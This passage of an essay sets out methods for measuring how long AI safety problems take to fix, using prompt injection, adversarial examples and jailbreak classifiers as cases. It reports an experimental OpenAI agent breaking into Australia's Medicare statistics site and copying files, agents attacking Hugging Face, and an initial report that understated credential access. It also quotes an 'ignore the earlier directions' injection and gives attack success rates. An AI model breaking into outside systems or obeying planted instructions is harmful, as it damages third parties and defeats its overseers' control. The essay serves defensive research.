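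Companies keep some findings private. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that the three companies paid outsiders for finding flaws in their AI agents, but kept quiet about the flaws. Ordinary software gives some idea of how large the gap between private and public lists can be. According to The Next Web, the security firm VulnCheck checked a ledger of 1,611 software flaws that Anthropic had found with the help of AI. Only 126 of them, about 8%, had become published CVEs, and more than 150 had passed the disclosure deadline in Anthropic's policy. Secrecy may not be the only reason for the gap, since some flaws may be waiting for a fix.

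Leaving out flaws that companies find privately can make the estimated time to fix too long or too short. A company may not disclose a flaw because it fixed it in a day, or because it has no fix and does not want to attract attackers. Outsiders cannot tell which is more common. Companies could help by publishing only the number of flaws they found each year and how many remain open, which would give attackers very little useful information.

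Records that rely on news coverage have a different gap, because a weakness in a little-known product may get no coverage and therefore no entry. Their dates can also be too late for measuring fix times. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. One entry, OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data* (2024), is dated 27 August 2024 and describes a Copilot flaw that Rehberger had found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Exposes User Data Risks* puts his blog post about it on 26 August. Microsoft had already patched the flaw by the date of the entry, so measuring from that date would give a negative fix time.

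Finally, people often publish a flaw only once there is a fix. Aim held back its account of EchoLeak until Microsoft had dealt with the risk, and the flaw's public record in GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, dates from 11 June, after the fix. This protects users, but a list built from such publications contains no open problems. Disclosure deadlines can add some. Rehberger, for example, published some flaws after 90 or 120 days even though the companies had not fixed them.

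Willison thinks that companies mostly left a flaw open when closing it would have made the tool much less useful. If he is right, a list of flaws published together with their fixes leaves out those with the hardest trade-offs. Those flaws may not yet have a mitigation whose drawbacks the developer would accept.

### Counting only the problems that are open today

The simplest way to list the problems is to write down every one that is open today. This over-represents long-lived problems, an effect statisticians call length bias.

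Here is an example with invented numbers. Twenty problems arise every year. Ten of them last exactly one year and ten last exactly nine, so the true mean fix time is 5 years. After this has gone on for at least nine years, someone lists everything that is open on a given day. Of the one-year problems, only the ten from the past year are still open. Of the nine-year problems, all ninety from the past nine years are. The list has 100 entries, and their average fix time will be:

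(10 × 1 + 90 × 9) / 100 = 8.2 years

Long-lived problems are half of all problems that arise but nine tenths of those open on a given day. In general, the average fix time for problems on such a list is the true mean plus the variance divided by the mean. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, here 4 × 4 = 16, so the list's average is 5 + 16/5 = 8.2 years. If every problem lasted five years, the variance would be zero and the list's average would equal the true mean. Length bias is therefore worst where fix times differ most. In the table of product flaws above, they range from one day to about eight months.

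Someone who made this list could not calculate the 8.2-year average yet, because the problems on it are still unsolved. On average, they would be halfway to being fixed, so their current ages would average 4.1 years, which is below the true mean of 5. The same list can therefore give an estimate that is too low, from averaging current ages, or too high, from waiting for every fix and averaging the full fix times.

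Research agendas are close to this kind of list, since they mostly list unsolved problems. To avoid length bias, one can list every problem that researchers documented in a given period, whether or not it is still open. In the invented example, a list of every problem that arose in one year would include ten of each kind and give the correct mean of 5 years.

### Counting only the problems already fixed

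A record that lists problems only once they are fixed has the opposite fault, called right truncation. Problems with quick fixes appear in it soon after they arise, and those with slow fixes appear only years later, so a young record contains mostly quick fixes.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that problems arise evenly over four years and have a constant hazard of being fixed, with a half-life of 5 years. The true mean fix time is then 7.2 years. Someone records each problem only on the day a developer fixes it. By the end of the four years, a problem that arose at the start has a 43% chance of being in the record, and one that arose six months before the end has a chance of about 7%. Overall, the record includes 23 of every 100 problems, with an average fix time of 1.2 years, a sixth of the true mean. It contains no evidence that the other 77 exist.

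If the same process continued for ten years, the record would hold 46 of every 100 problems, and their average time to fix would be 2.6 years. That average would have more than doubled without any change in how fast developers fix problems.

Right truncation can also make it look as if developers are getting faster. In the four-year record, the fixed problems that arose at the very start took an average of 1.8 years to fix. Those that arose exactly one year before the end took an average of 0.5 years, because the record does not yet include any that take longer than a year. A chart of fix times by starting year would show the average falling by more than two thirds, although the hazard never changed. A claim that AI safety problems now get fixed faster needs a check for this effect.

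Linux kernel developers build their security list mostly by starting from fixes and working back to the flaws. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs*, a flaw gets a CVE number automatically only after developers have applied a fix to a stable version. A team of three or four senior engineers reviews every change that goes into a stable release and votes on whether it deserves a number. Anyone can ask for a number before a fix exists, but known flaws that have no fix in any version are mostly missing from the list.

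A flaw that developers have fixed in one version can still be open in another. The kernel study required two dates for each pair of a flaw and a version, which removed about 13,000 of some 45,900 pairs, including any still waiting for a fix. The researchers note that unresolved flaws persist in older versions, which suggests that the requirement removed more of the slow cases from those versions.

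The documentation mentions other gaps. Flaws in versions that the kernel team no longer supports get no number, so a flaw that outlasts its version's support never appears on the list. The team also sometimes misses a fix that should have had a number. It is deliberately cautious and gives numbers to any fix that might matter for security, which adds many ordinary bugs to the list. Anyone using the list to estimate how long security flaws last would first need to separate out these bugs.

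Right truncation probably biases the kernel data less than it would bias AI data, because the kernel is old enough for many slow fixes to have happened. If problems had arisen at a steady rate for longer than the longest fix time, the fixes in any one year would be a fair sample of fix times. AI safety problems are too recent for that. A record of fixed weaknesses in chatbots that began in 2022 cannot contain a fix time of more than five years until late 2027 at the earliest.

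### Checking someone else's list

A reader can often spot these biases without seeing the missing problems. The best question is how many problems researchers documented in one early year, and what happened to each. Someone who collected fixes instead of following a cohort of problems can't answer it. The table lists other signs of bias.

| Sign | Likely cause | Effect on the fix time |
|---|---|---|
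| Every problem has a fix date | Right truncation, or flaws published only with their fix | Too short |
| The longest fix time is close to the age of the record | Right truncation | Too short |
| Fix times fall steadily for recent problems | Right truncation | A speed-up that may not be real |
| All the problems were open on one date | Length bias | Too long once all are fixed, often too short if someone averages current ages |
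| Hardly any problem has a fix within weeks | Silent fixes missing | Too long |
| Experts named the problems from memory | Famous problems over-represented | Probably too long |
| Start dates match the dates of news stories | Media-driven records | Too short, sometimes negative |
| Many entries share a product or a remedy | Instances counted as separate problems | Often too short, with too little uncertainty |
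| No entries come from developers' own records | Private findings missing | Could go either way |

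## Dating the first documentation of a problem

Every problem on the list needs a start date, and most have several possible ones. People may predict a weakness, run into it, report it privately, demonstrate it in public, write a paper about it and name it at different times. These dates fall within ten months of each other for prompt injection, but can be almost ten years apart for adversarial images, depending on how one defines the problem.

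### Seven possible start dates

| Clock starts at | What speaks for it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical prediction | It is the earliest warning anyone could have acted on | How long did the field have to prepare? |
| First occurrence | Exposure begins here, even if nobody notices | How long were people at risk? |
| Private report | It usually has an exact date, and the developer can start work | How fast does a developer respond once it knows? |
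| Public demonstration | Every developer can see it and repeat it | How long does the field take to produce a remedy? |
| Paper | It is dated, detailed and easy to find again | How long does research on the problem take? |
| Naming | People can search for the name | How long has the field treated this as one problem? |
| First harmful incident | It matters most to the public and to regulators | How long does harm go on before a remedy arrives? |

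The date a problem was first predicted makes a poor start date because predictions are easy to find in hindsight and rarely give developers anything to test a fix against. The first occurrence often goes unrecorded, since a model may have had a weakness from its release without anyone looking for it.

The date of a private report is the right starting point for judging how one company handled one flaw. It is less suitable for a general weakness, because other developers cannot work on a problem they have not heard of. A weakness may get its name years after people first understood it, or a day after. Harm can also come early, when attackers are the first to demonstrate a weakness. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of attacks on machine learning, describes how spammers did this in 2005, when they began hiding their messages inside attached pictures to get past filters that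 read only text.

For a general weakness, the best starting point is usually the earliest dated public record that describes the weakness and shows it on a working system, in enough detail for a stranger to repeat the demonstration.

### Prompt injection

On 3 May 2022 the AI security company Preamble emailed OpenAI about a weakness in GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI sold access to. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes, and Preamble sent more examples the next day. Preamble kept the report private until 22 September.

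By then the weakness was public. On 11 September Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter in which he asked GPT-3 to translate a text into French. The text contained an instruction to ignore the earlier directions and write "Haha pwned!!", and the model followed it, even when his prompt warned that the text might contain tricks. The next day Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name by analogy with SQL injection, in which a program also joins its own instructions and a stranger's text into one string. He also linked to a page where readers could try the example.

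On 15 September a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer tweets about remote work. Strangers made it reveal its instructions, and one got it to write that it would overthrow the president. This could count as the first harmful incident, but Selvi (2022) wrote in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, published by the security firm NCC Group, that people had attacked such systems mostly for fun.

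Selvi credited Jon Cefalu with the first report, in May, and Goodside with the first public release, but Selvi's reference for the May date is Preamble's own post. Confirming the date independently would require OpenAI's copy of the email.

In February 2023, in *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues described indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in material that the model retrieves, without having to use the product. The researchers demonstrated it on their own test applications and on real systems, including Microsoft's Bing Chat, and called it a "novel attack vector".

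| Date | Event | Days after the private report |
|---|---|---|
| 3 May 2022 | Preamble's private report | 0 |
| 11 September 2022 | Goodside's public examples | 131 |
| 12 September 2022 | Willison's name for the attack | 132 |
| 15 September 2022 | Release of the Twitter bot | 135 |
| 22 September 2022 | Preamble's report made public | 142 |
| 5 December 2022 | NCC Group's note | 216 |
| February 2023 | Paper on the indirect form | 274 to 301 |

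Under the rule about public demonstrations, the start date is 11 September 2022. Preamble also put a paper online that month, perhaps a few days before Goodside's posts, which would make the start date earlier by about a week at most.

Direct and indirect injection belong to one class, because a model that reliably kept instructions apart from data would resist both, and Willison suggested that kind of separation in his first post. The start date therefore stays in 2022. There is a case for February 2023, since many of the worrying cases are indirect, such as the planted email that made OpenAI's browser agent send a resignation letter. If indirect injection is listed as a separate problem, February 2023 is its start date.

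The choice of start date makes little difference for prompt injection, which is still open. In early October 2026, its minimum fix time is 4.4 years from the private report, 4.1 years from the public examples and about 3.6 years from the paper on the indirect form. The choice would make a large difference for a problem that was fixed quickly. If a developer had fixed prompt injection on 5 December 2022, the fix time would be seven months from the private report and less than three months from the public examples.

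### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input, such as an image, that someone has altered to mislead a machine learning system. Many papers date the study of these examples to 2014, which Biggio and Roli call a misconception.

Documented attacks on machine learning start in 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed soon after by Lowd and Meek, studied how to get spam past filters. The filters were linear classifiers, which give each word a weight and add up the weights. An attacker can fool them with a few changes that leave the message readable, either disguising the words that count most towards spam or adding words that count against it. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), a survey by other researchers, also lists spam detectors as the first learned security tools to be attacked.

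Some attacks on spam filters, however, are examples of a different problem. The survey describes a 2011 attack by Huang and colleagues on the filter SpamBayes. They sent it messages full of dictionary words, so that after training on those messages it mistook ordinary mail for spam. That attack corrupts the training data, while an adversarial example alters an input after training. A remedy for one may do nothing for the other, so the SpamBayes attack does not show when adversarial images were first documented.

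Attacks on neural networks, the kind of system behind modern image classifiers, appeared in 2013. That year Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and tried to fool it. The detector used a nonlinear classifier, which does not simply add up weights, and their strongest attack succeeded with only 0.025% of the malicious files. They said they had no rigorous explanation but guessed that the nonlinear structure made the detector hard to fool.

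Biggio and colleagues suspected that the attack suited only linear classifiers. They computed the gradient, the direction in which changing an input changes the classifier's output fastest, and used it to alter the input step by step. This fooled nonlinear classifiers and neural networks, including ones that read handwritten digits. Šrndić and Laskov later used the method to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all.

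Szegedy and colleagues found the same effect independently while studying what image classifiers pay attention to. They looked for the smallest change to a picture that would change the classifier's answer. They expected visible changes to the object or its background, but the changes were almost invisible. Their paper went online in December 2013 and appeared at a conference in 2014, so some authors date it to 2013 and others to 2014.

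The start date therefore depends on how the problem is defined. If the problem is that altered inputs can mislead a learned classifier, it dates from 2004 and is about 22 years old. If the problem is that changes too small for people to notice can mislead an image classifier, it dates from 2013 and is almost 13 years old. The later date fits an entry called "adversarial images".

The end date has to match the definition too. Before 2010, researchers were already working on simple defences for linear spam filters. These defences spread the weight more evenly across words, so that a spammer would have to change more of them. Counting from spam filters in 2004 until image classifiers become robust combines the start of one problem with the end of another.

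Biggio and Roli also have a stake in the question, because the credit could go to their own 2013 attack instead of the one by Szegedy and colleagues. Anyone can check the dates of the papers they cite, but their interest could affect their judgement of whether work on spam and work on images belong to one problem.

### When an old remark looks like a discovery

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. When researchers try to date the first documentation of a problem, this bias makes an old remark look like a discovery.

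In 2006 Barreno and colleagues questioned whether machine learning was suitable for settings with an adversary, and sorted the possible attacks into types. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov, who specialised in this kind of attack, tested a nonlinear classifier and were surprised at how robust it seemed. If specialists could still believe then that such classifiers were robust, the 2006 paper had not documented the weakness in neural networks, though today it can read like a prediction of adversarial images.

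Prompt injection has similar forerunners. Willison's post links to research on universal adversarial triggers, strings of text that make a language model give a chosen prediction whatever text they are added to. A developer who read this research before 2022 would probably not have concluded that a translation tool might follow instructions in the text it was translating, though people who know about prompt injection can easily see it as an early case.

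One test of whether a text documents a problem is whether a reader at the time could have reproduced the problem from that text alone. Copying out the exact passage that meets this test helps rule out vague remarks, which won't contain one.

The opposite mistake is to start from the most famous paper, which makes the start date too late and the fix time too short if an earlier paper documented the problem. Biggio and Roli describe several findings that researchers on deep networks rediscovered years later, such as that an attacker who cannot see a system's inner workings can build a stand-in model and use it to prepare attacks.

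### An OpenAI agent in an Australian government site

The dates can be hard to settle even for a recent incident with good records. In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, OpenAI asked an experimental agent about government spending on medicines for skin conditions. The agent did not have all the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the agent found a way into non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with figures on the national health insurance system. It ran commands and copied internal files, but OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent saw anyone's medical records.

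The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) puts the access on 18 June, OpenAI's discovery in August and its notice to the government on 10 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI had begun reviewing past activity after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July.

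The notice went to an address for security tips from the public, and staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, saw it almost 36 hours later. On 15 September they confirmed the vulnerability and took the site offline. The government had made the breach public by 24 September, when *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported it.

| Event | Date in Australia | Days since the access |
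|---|---|---|
| Agent enters the site | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI has documented the incident | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 83 |
| Services Australia takes the site offline | 15 September | 88 |
| Government has made the breach public | By 24 September | 97 |

The time to fix the website flaw runs from the email of 10 September. The site was offline five days later, which stopped the exposure but did not repair the flaw.

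The AI safety problem is the broader one of agents breaking into outside systems during training and testing. The Medicare case is not its first public record, because the attack on Hugging Face became known earlier, but it moves the first known occurrence back from July to June. That date may move again, since OpenAI is now reviewing tests as far back as November 2025. A lag measured from the first occurrence would grow each time such a review found an older case, even though the speed of repair had not changed.

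The case also shows a gap in the rule about public demonstrations. The model was internal, so outsiders could not repeat what it did. If the rule required repetition, problems that appear only in unreleased models would never get a start date. One way to close the gap is to accept a public account that someone outside the company has confirmed, as Services Australia did when its own testers found the vulnerability.

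Early records can also contain mistakes. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence of access to credentials, such as passwords and keys. According to IT-Online, OpenAI later said the model had retrieved credentials. The email still counts as a record of the break-in because it correctly described how the model got in.

OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had learnt to inform people sooner, even with partial information. Earlier notice would shorten the 29 days between 12 August and 10 September. Lags measured from the first occurrence would then fall even if developers took just as long to find remedies.

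### How long problems go unnoticed

The 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach are a detection delay, the time between an event and someone noticing it. There is little data on how long such delays usually are for AI systems. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, August 2026) covers 36 real failures of AI systems, drawn from public sources such as court documents and company reports. The median detection delay was 72 hours. Across five types of failure, the median ranged from 2 hours for infrastructure faults, such as servers running out of memory, to 720 hours (30 days) for faults in the tests that should have caught other failures.

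These figures are rough because each type contains only 4 to 13 incidents and Bajaj labelled them alone. A second engineer independently labelled 20 of the incidents and agreed on every type, but did not check the delays. The median also cannot be three days if, as Bajaj reports, 19 of the 36 failures were silent, which the paper defines as coming to light weeks to months later.

The sample also leaves out failures that nobody has noticed yet, so real delays are probably longer. This is the same right truncation that affects fix times, applied to detection times. OpenAI's 54-day delay was 18 times Bajaj's median, and the company found the breach only because another incident prompted it to look.

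The time people were exposed to a problem is the detection delay plus the fix time. Bajaj's medians are too uncertain to use as a standard correction for the delay, so it is better to look up the delay for each problem and mark it as unknown where there is no record.

### A procedure for start dates

The first step is to write a rule for what counts as the first documentation of a problem, before looking up any dates. Otherwise, someone who already knows that a problem took years to fix may unintentionally choose the event that fits their view of the field. The rule should state what the problem includes, what counts as a demonstration, and whether private reports and unreleased models count. If a case shows that the rule needs changing, every problem on the list needs rechecking under the new one.

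Dates should come from the first version of each record. Preamble's post is now dated 2 March 2026, almost four years after the report it describes. It gives the date of that report as "05/03/2022", which a European reader could take for 5 March. Willison's post is dated 12 September 2022 but mentions the Twitter bot of 15 September and includes a note from April 2023. The AI Incident Database's *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) is an older copy of the post, with different wording in the sentence that introduces the name. Archived copies like this help show what an author had written by a given day.

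All dates should also use one time zone. The older copy dates Goodside's tweet to 12 September, while Willison, writing on 12 September, dated it to the day before. Both are right, because the number in the tweet's address encodes a posting time of about 1 a.m. on 12 September in universal time, when it was still the evening of the 11th in California. In the Medicare case, 18 June is the American date of the access and 10 September is the Australian date of the email, so the gap comes out as 84 days instead of 83. A one-day error hardly matters over four years, but it could double the measured fix time of a flaw that a company patched overnight.

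Two people should then date every problem independently, using the written rule. They should compare their dates, since agreement on the type of problem, as in Bajaj's study, does not show that they would choose the same day. They often disagree because each had a slightly different problem in mind, and a clearer definition will settle those cases. It is useful to publish how often they disagreed and by how much.

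Some doubt about the date will remain, so each entry needs an earliest and a latest defensible date as well as the one the rule gives. For prompt injection these could be 3 May 2022 and February 2023, and for adversarial examples 2004 and 2014. The estimate should be run twice, once with all the earliest dates and once with all the latest. The table shows both runs for five invented problems, all fixed.

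| Invented problem | Months to fix, earliest start | Months to fix, latest start |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 |
| B | 16 | 12 |
| C | 24 | 21 |
| D | 36 | 30 |
| E | 154 | 46 |
| Median | 24 | 21 |
| Mean | 48 | 23 |

The median changes by three months, while the mean more than doubles. Almost all of the increase in the mean comes from problem E, whose start date moves by nine years, as that of adversarial examples does. It would be fair to report the median as "21 to 24 months", but reporting only the mean would hide that it depends mostly on how one problem is defined.

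## Defining a deployable mitigation

A fix time ends on the day a developer first has a deployable mitigation. People also call a problem "fixed" at other points, from the first paper that proposes a remedy to the day the harm has visibly stopped, which can be decades later.

### Seven possible end points

| End point | What "fixed" means here | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed in a paper | The remedy worked in its authors' own tests | The tests may have been too easy |
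| Reproduced by others | Other researchers got similar results | They may have used the same weak attacks |
| Holds up under adaptive attack | Attackers who know the defence and adjust to it rarely succeed | The remedy may make the product useless or too expensive |
| Affordable | The product still does its job at a price the developer accepts | Nobody may be using it yet |
| Shipped by one developer | Users of one product have the remedy | Everyone else is still exposed |
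| Shipped by most developers | Most people who need the remedy have it | Attackers may have found a way round it |
| Confirmed in use | Records from real use show less harm | The harm may have fallen for another reason |

The fix time ends when one developer ships a remedy that is affordable and holds up under adaptive attack. Adoption by other developers needs a separate date.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) showed that many published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection failed once attackers adapted to them. A defence's publication date is therefore a poor end date for measuring how long a fix took, though it is the easiest to find.

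How well a defence works can depend on how persistent the attacker is. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026), researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm developed PIPETTE, a method that trains AI agents to check that each action serves the user's request. Off-the-shelf attacks succeeded in less than 0.5% of attempts. Attackers who kept rewriting their text for around 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks, which the researchers chose because they were known weak spots.

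Remedies don't always reach the end points in this order. A remedy can ship before the public has any measurement of how well it works. In December 2025 OpenAI gave every user of its Atlas browser a model retrained to resist prompt injection, but its announcement didn't include a figure for how many fewer attacks succeeded. If outside testers later show that a product released in March meets the definition of a fix, the end date should still be the March release date, because users had the protection from then on.

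### A rule that a coder can apply

Coders assign dates and categories to the problems on the list. Two coders with the same records should arrive at the same end date. To do so, they need a rule that specifies a measure, a threshold, a cost limit, a test by someone other than the remedy's author, and a period over which the result must hold.

For prompt injection, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an agent follows the planted instructions. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured it for 19 models on computer tasks such as fixing errors and organising files. The average was 19.6% when another AI model judged the runs and 15.4% when automatic checks looked for evidence such as a stolen file. The two methods can rank models differently. GPT-5.4 scored 12.6% with the AI judge and 19.6% with the checks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate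 with the AI judge, 3.2%, but only because a spending cap had cut its runs short.

The result also depends on the software that connects a model to its tools. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 attacks that had worked in a simple research set-up and repeated them in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102, or 22%, worked again. Some of that drop may be chance, since an attack that worked once will sometimes fail on a second try, even in the same set-up.

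The measure should also specify how many attempts the attacker gets. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker with 250 attempts would have a 71% chance of succeeding at least once.

None of these measures has an agreed threshold. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) compared four models using two thresholds they called arbitrary: 60% accuracy on a test of hazardous chemistry knowledge and 20% compliance with dangerous requests. A coder's threshold will be somewhat arbitrary too, so coders should set it before looking up any results. It helps to repeat the estimate with a stricter and a looser threshold.

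Bowen and colleagues also argue that developers should test models both with and without their safeguards. A weak model can look safe only because it doesn't know how to do the harmful thing, and the same safeguards may fail on a stronger model.

The definition should limit how much ability the system loses as well as how much money the mitigation costs. In one test that Help Net Security describes, a detection tool called PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than PIPETTE did. It also discarded every email or document it flagged, including the information the agent needed, and the agent finished only 16% of its users' tasks.

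The same defence can lower one model's performance and raise another's. When Nguyen and colleagues explicitly instructed agents to ignore planted commands, the average attack success rate fell from 58.2% to 14.3% on tasks chosen because agents were vulnerable there. Task completion fell by 16.9 percentage points for Gemma 3 12B but rose by 42.4 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The limit on performance loss therefore has to apply to a named product. If the developer leaves the defence on by default, that is a good sign that the loss is acceptable.

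The outside testers should know how the defence works and be free to publish failures. In the public competition behind *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), entrants got every model tested to take harmful actions, and some attacks worked on 21 of the 41 behaviours they targeted. The study did not cover the extra filters that many companies put around their models. Its results may therefore overstate how vulnerable finished products are, so a coder needs a test of the product as people use it.

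Finally, the result should hold long enough that attackers have had time to respond and the developer has probably released another model. The table gives one possible rule for an AI agent that reads email. The numbers are invented.

| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Measure | Share of 200 test tasks in which the agent obeys a planted instruction, when the attacker knows the defence and has 100 attempts at each task |
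| Threshold | At most 2% of tasks |
| Cost limit | At most 2 percentage points fewer ordinary tasks completed, with the defence on by default |
| Outside test | Testers who work for neither the developer nor the remedy's authors |
| Period | 12 months, including the developer's next model |

PIPETTE would probably meet the limit on lost performance, since one retrained model finished 65% of ordinary tasks, up from 62% before retraining. It would probably fail the threshold, because persistent attackers exploited up to 10% of the weak spots. Only its own developers have tested it, and only on small models.

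A product released less than 12 months ago cannot yet meet the whole rule. If it meets every other part, the coder can mark the fix as provisional and count the problem as open in the main estimate and as fixed in a second one.

### Prompt injection: training the model

One defense against prompt injection is to train the model to rank instructions by their source. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares language models to a computer on which every program has full control. It proposes training models to follow the more trusted source when instructions conflict, so that a developer's instructions outrank a user's, and both outrank text from a web page.

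Two years later, no published method trained a model on more than three or four levels of trust, according to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). The paper proposes five levels and penalizes more serious violations more heavily during training.

Training a model this way teaches it to prefer trusted instructions but doesn't guarantee that it will follow them. David C makes a similar point about tools that detect attacks and methods of marking text as data.

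Newer models are not reliably better at resisting attacks. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, GPT-5 followed planted instructions in 26.3% of attacked runs, compared with 16.8% for the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-5 often seemed to treat the planted instructions as a necessary part of the task and carried them out along with the user's work.

Training on more attacks can also make a model less safe. PIPETTE used two automated attack tools against the same small model. One found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. PIPETTE then retrained the model on each collection separately and tested both versions on unseen attacks. At worst, attackers hijacked the version trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, and the other in 11. This is a small test, but the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of four set-ups. PIPETTE suggests one reason is that the tools kept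 rewording a few tricks, so the larger collection added few new ideas. A developer's claim to have trained on thousands of attacks is therefore weak evidence of a fix.

OpenAI's update to Atlas used this kind of training. The company's automated attacker could read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders cannot see, so it may have tested the agent harder than most real attackers would. But OpenAI tested its own product and said that the nature of prompt injection makes guaranteed protection difficult. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, that such testing can catch obvious failures but doesn't change the underlying problem. Under the rule, the update counts as shipped, but it lacks the measure, the outside test and the 12-month result.

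### Prompt injection: limiting what the agent can do

The other main approach assumes that attackers will sometimes fool the model and limits the damage they can do. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues propose that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a harmful action. They describe six designs that follow this principle to some degree.

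| Design | How it works | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The agent cannot react to what it finds |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads untrusted text | Planted text can still change the content of an action |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a simple answer, such as yes or no | A document can still get itself wrongly classified |
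| Two models | One model uses tools but never reads untrusted text, and another reads the text but has no tools | The model with the tools has to work without seeing the text |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program for the whole task, which then runs on the untrusted text | Planted text can still change the content of an action |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | It protects only against some injections in the request itself |

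Suppose a user asks an agent to email today's schedule to their boss. With "plan, then execute", the agent first decides on two steps, reading today's calendar and sending an email to the boss's address. If an attacker has hidden instructions in a calendar entry, the agent reads them only after those steps are fixed. The attacker cannot add a step or change the address, but can still change what the email says.

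Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), at Google and ETH Zurich, built CaMeL, a system that follows the "code, then execute" design. David C recommends their paper and the one by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues. He also cites a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model reading text from someone should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, an agent that reads email from strangers would have no access to sensitive tools.

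By March 2026 OpenAI was describing a similar approach in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection*. The company wrote that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble the tricks fraudsters use on people. One attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 worked half the time in testing. Filters that try to recognise malicious text usually miss such attacks, so OpenAI wants to limit the impact of those that succeed. Its Safe Url feature is meant to detect when an agent is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, and either block the transfer or ask the user to confirm it. OpenAI also wrote that most of the attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses, but it gave no rate, and it cannot count attacks it doesn't know about.

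### Whether design limits count as a fix

The best argument for counting design limits as a deployable mitigation is that attackers can't get around them by rewording an attack. Ordinary software enforces the list of permitted steps, so an attacker who knows how the defence works still cannot make the agent email someone else. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues show how developers could apply the designs to ten kinds of application, including a customer service chatbot and a tool for screening job applicants. A chatbot that only needs to find an order or point to a settings page would lose little by being limited to a fixed list of actions. Limiting damage also fits the normal meaning of mitigation. Ziosi and colleagues use the term for any measure that reduces the likelihood or severity of harm.

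The strongest objection is that the designs work by making agents less general. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees as long as they depend on current language models. In *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) explain that a missing piece of software can break such an agent's fixed plan, and that someone fixing a bug cannot know in advance which files they will need. If the agent is allowed to change its plan, untrusted text can influence the plan again.

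Existing tests may also understate how much the limits reduce an agent's usefulness. Only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a popular test of prompt injection defences, require the agent to change its plan or permissions. Xiang and colleagues add that such tests use fixed attacks, so defences can look more useful and more secure than they are. Nguyen and colleagues adapted two such systems and found that one greatly reduced the number of tasks completed on most of the models tested, while the other, modelled on CaMeL, barely reduced successful attacks. Those results may reflect the adaptations more than the original designs.

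Asking users to confirm risky actions is a weaker limit, because tired or overloaded people approve things they shouldn't. If an agent asks for confirmation fifty times a day, the user may stop reading the requests.

Design limits can count as a fix for narrow products if outside tests show that a released product meets the rule. They don't solve the problem for general-purpose agents, because developers can only get the protection by giving up the feature people wanted. The list should have separate entries for narrow and general-purpose agents, and the general-purpose entry is still open as of October 2026.

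A deployable mitigation doesn't have to stop every attack. David C and OpenAI doubt that prompt injection will ever be fully solved, but even if they are right, a general-purpose agent could one day meet a 2% threshold.

### Jailbreaks and classifier safeguards

Anthropic introduced a safeguard against jailbreaks in *Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025). The classifiers are separate models that check users' requests and the main model's answers, but only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

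The 2025 system refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to computing costs. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic write that this made the system less practical to deploy. They developed three newer versions and paid people to try to jailbreak each one into giving detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

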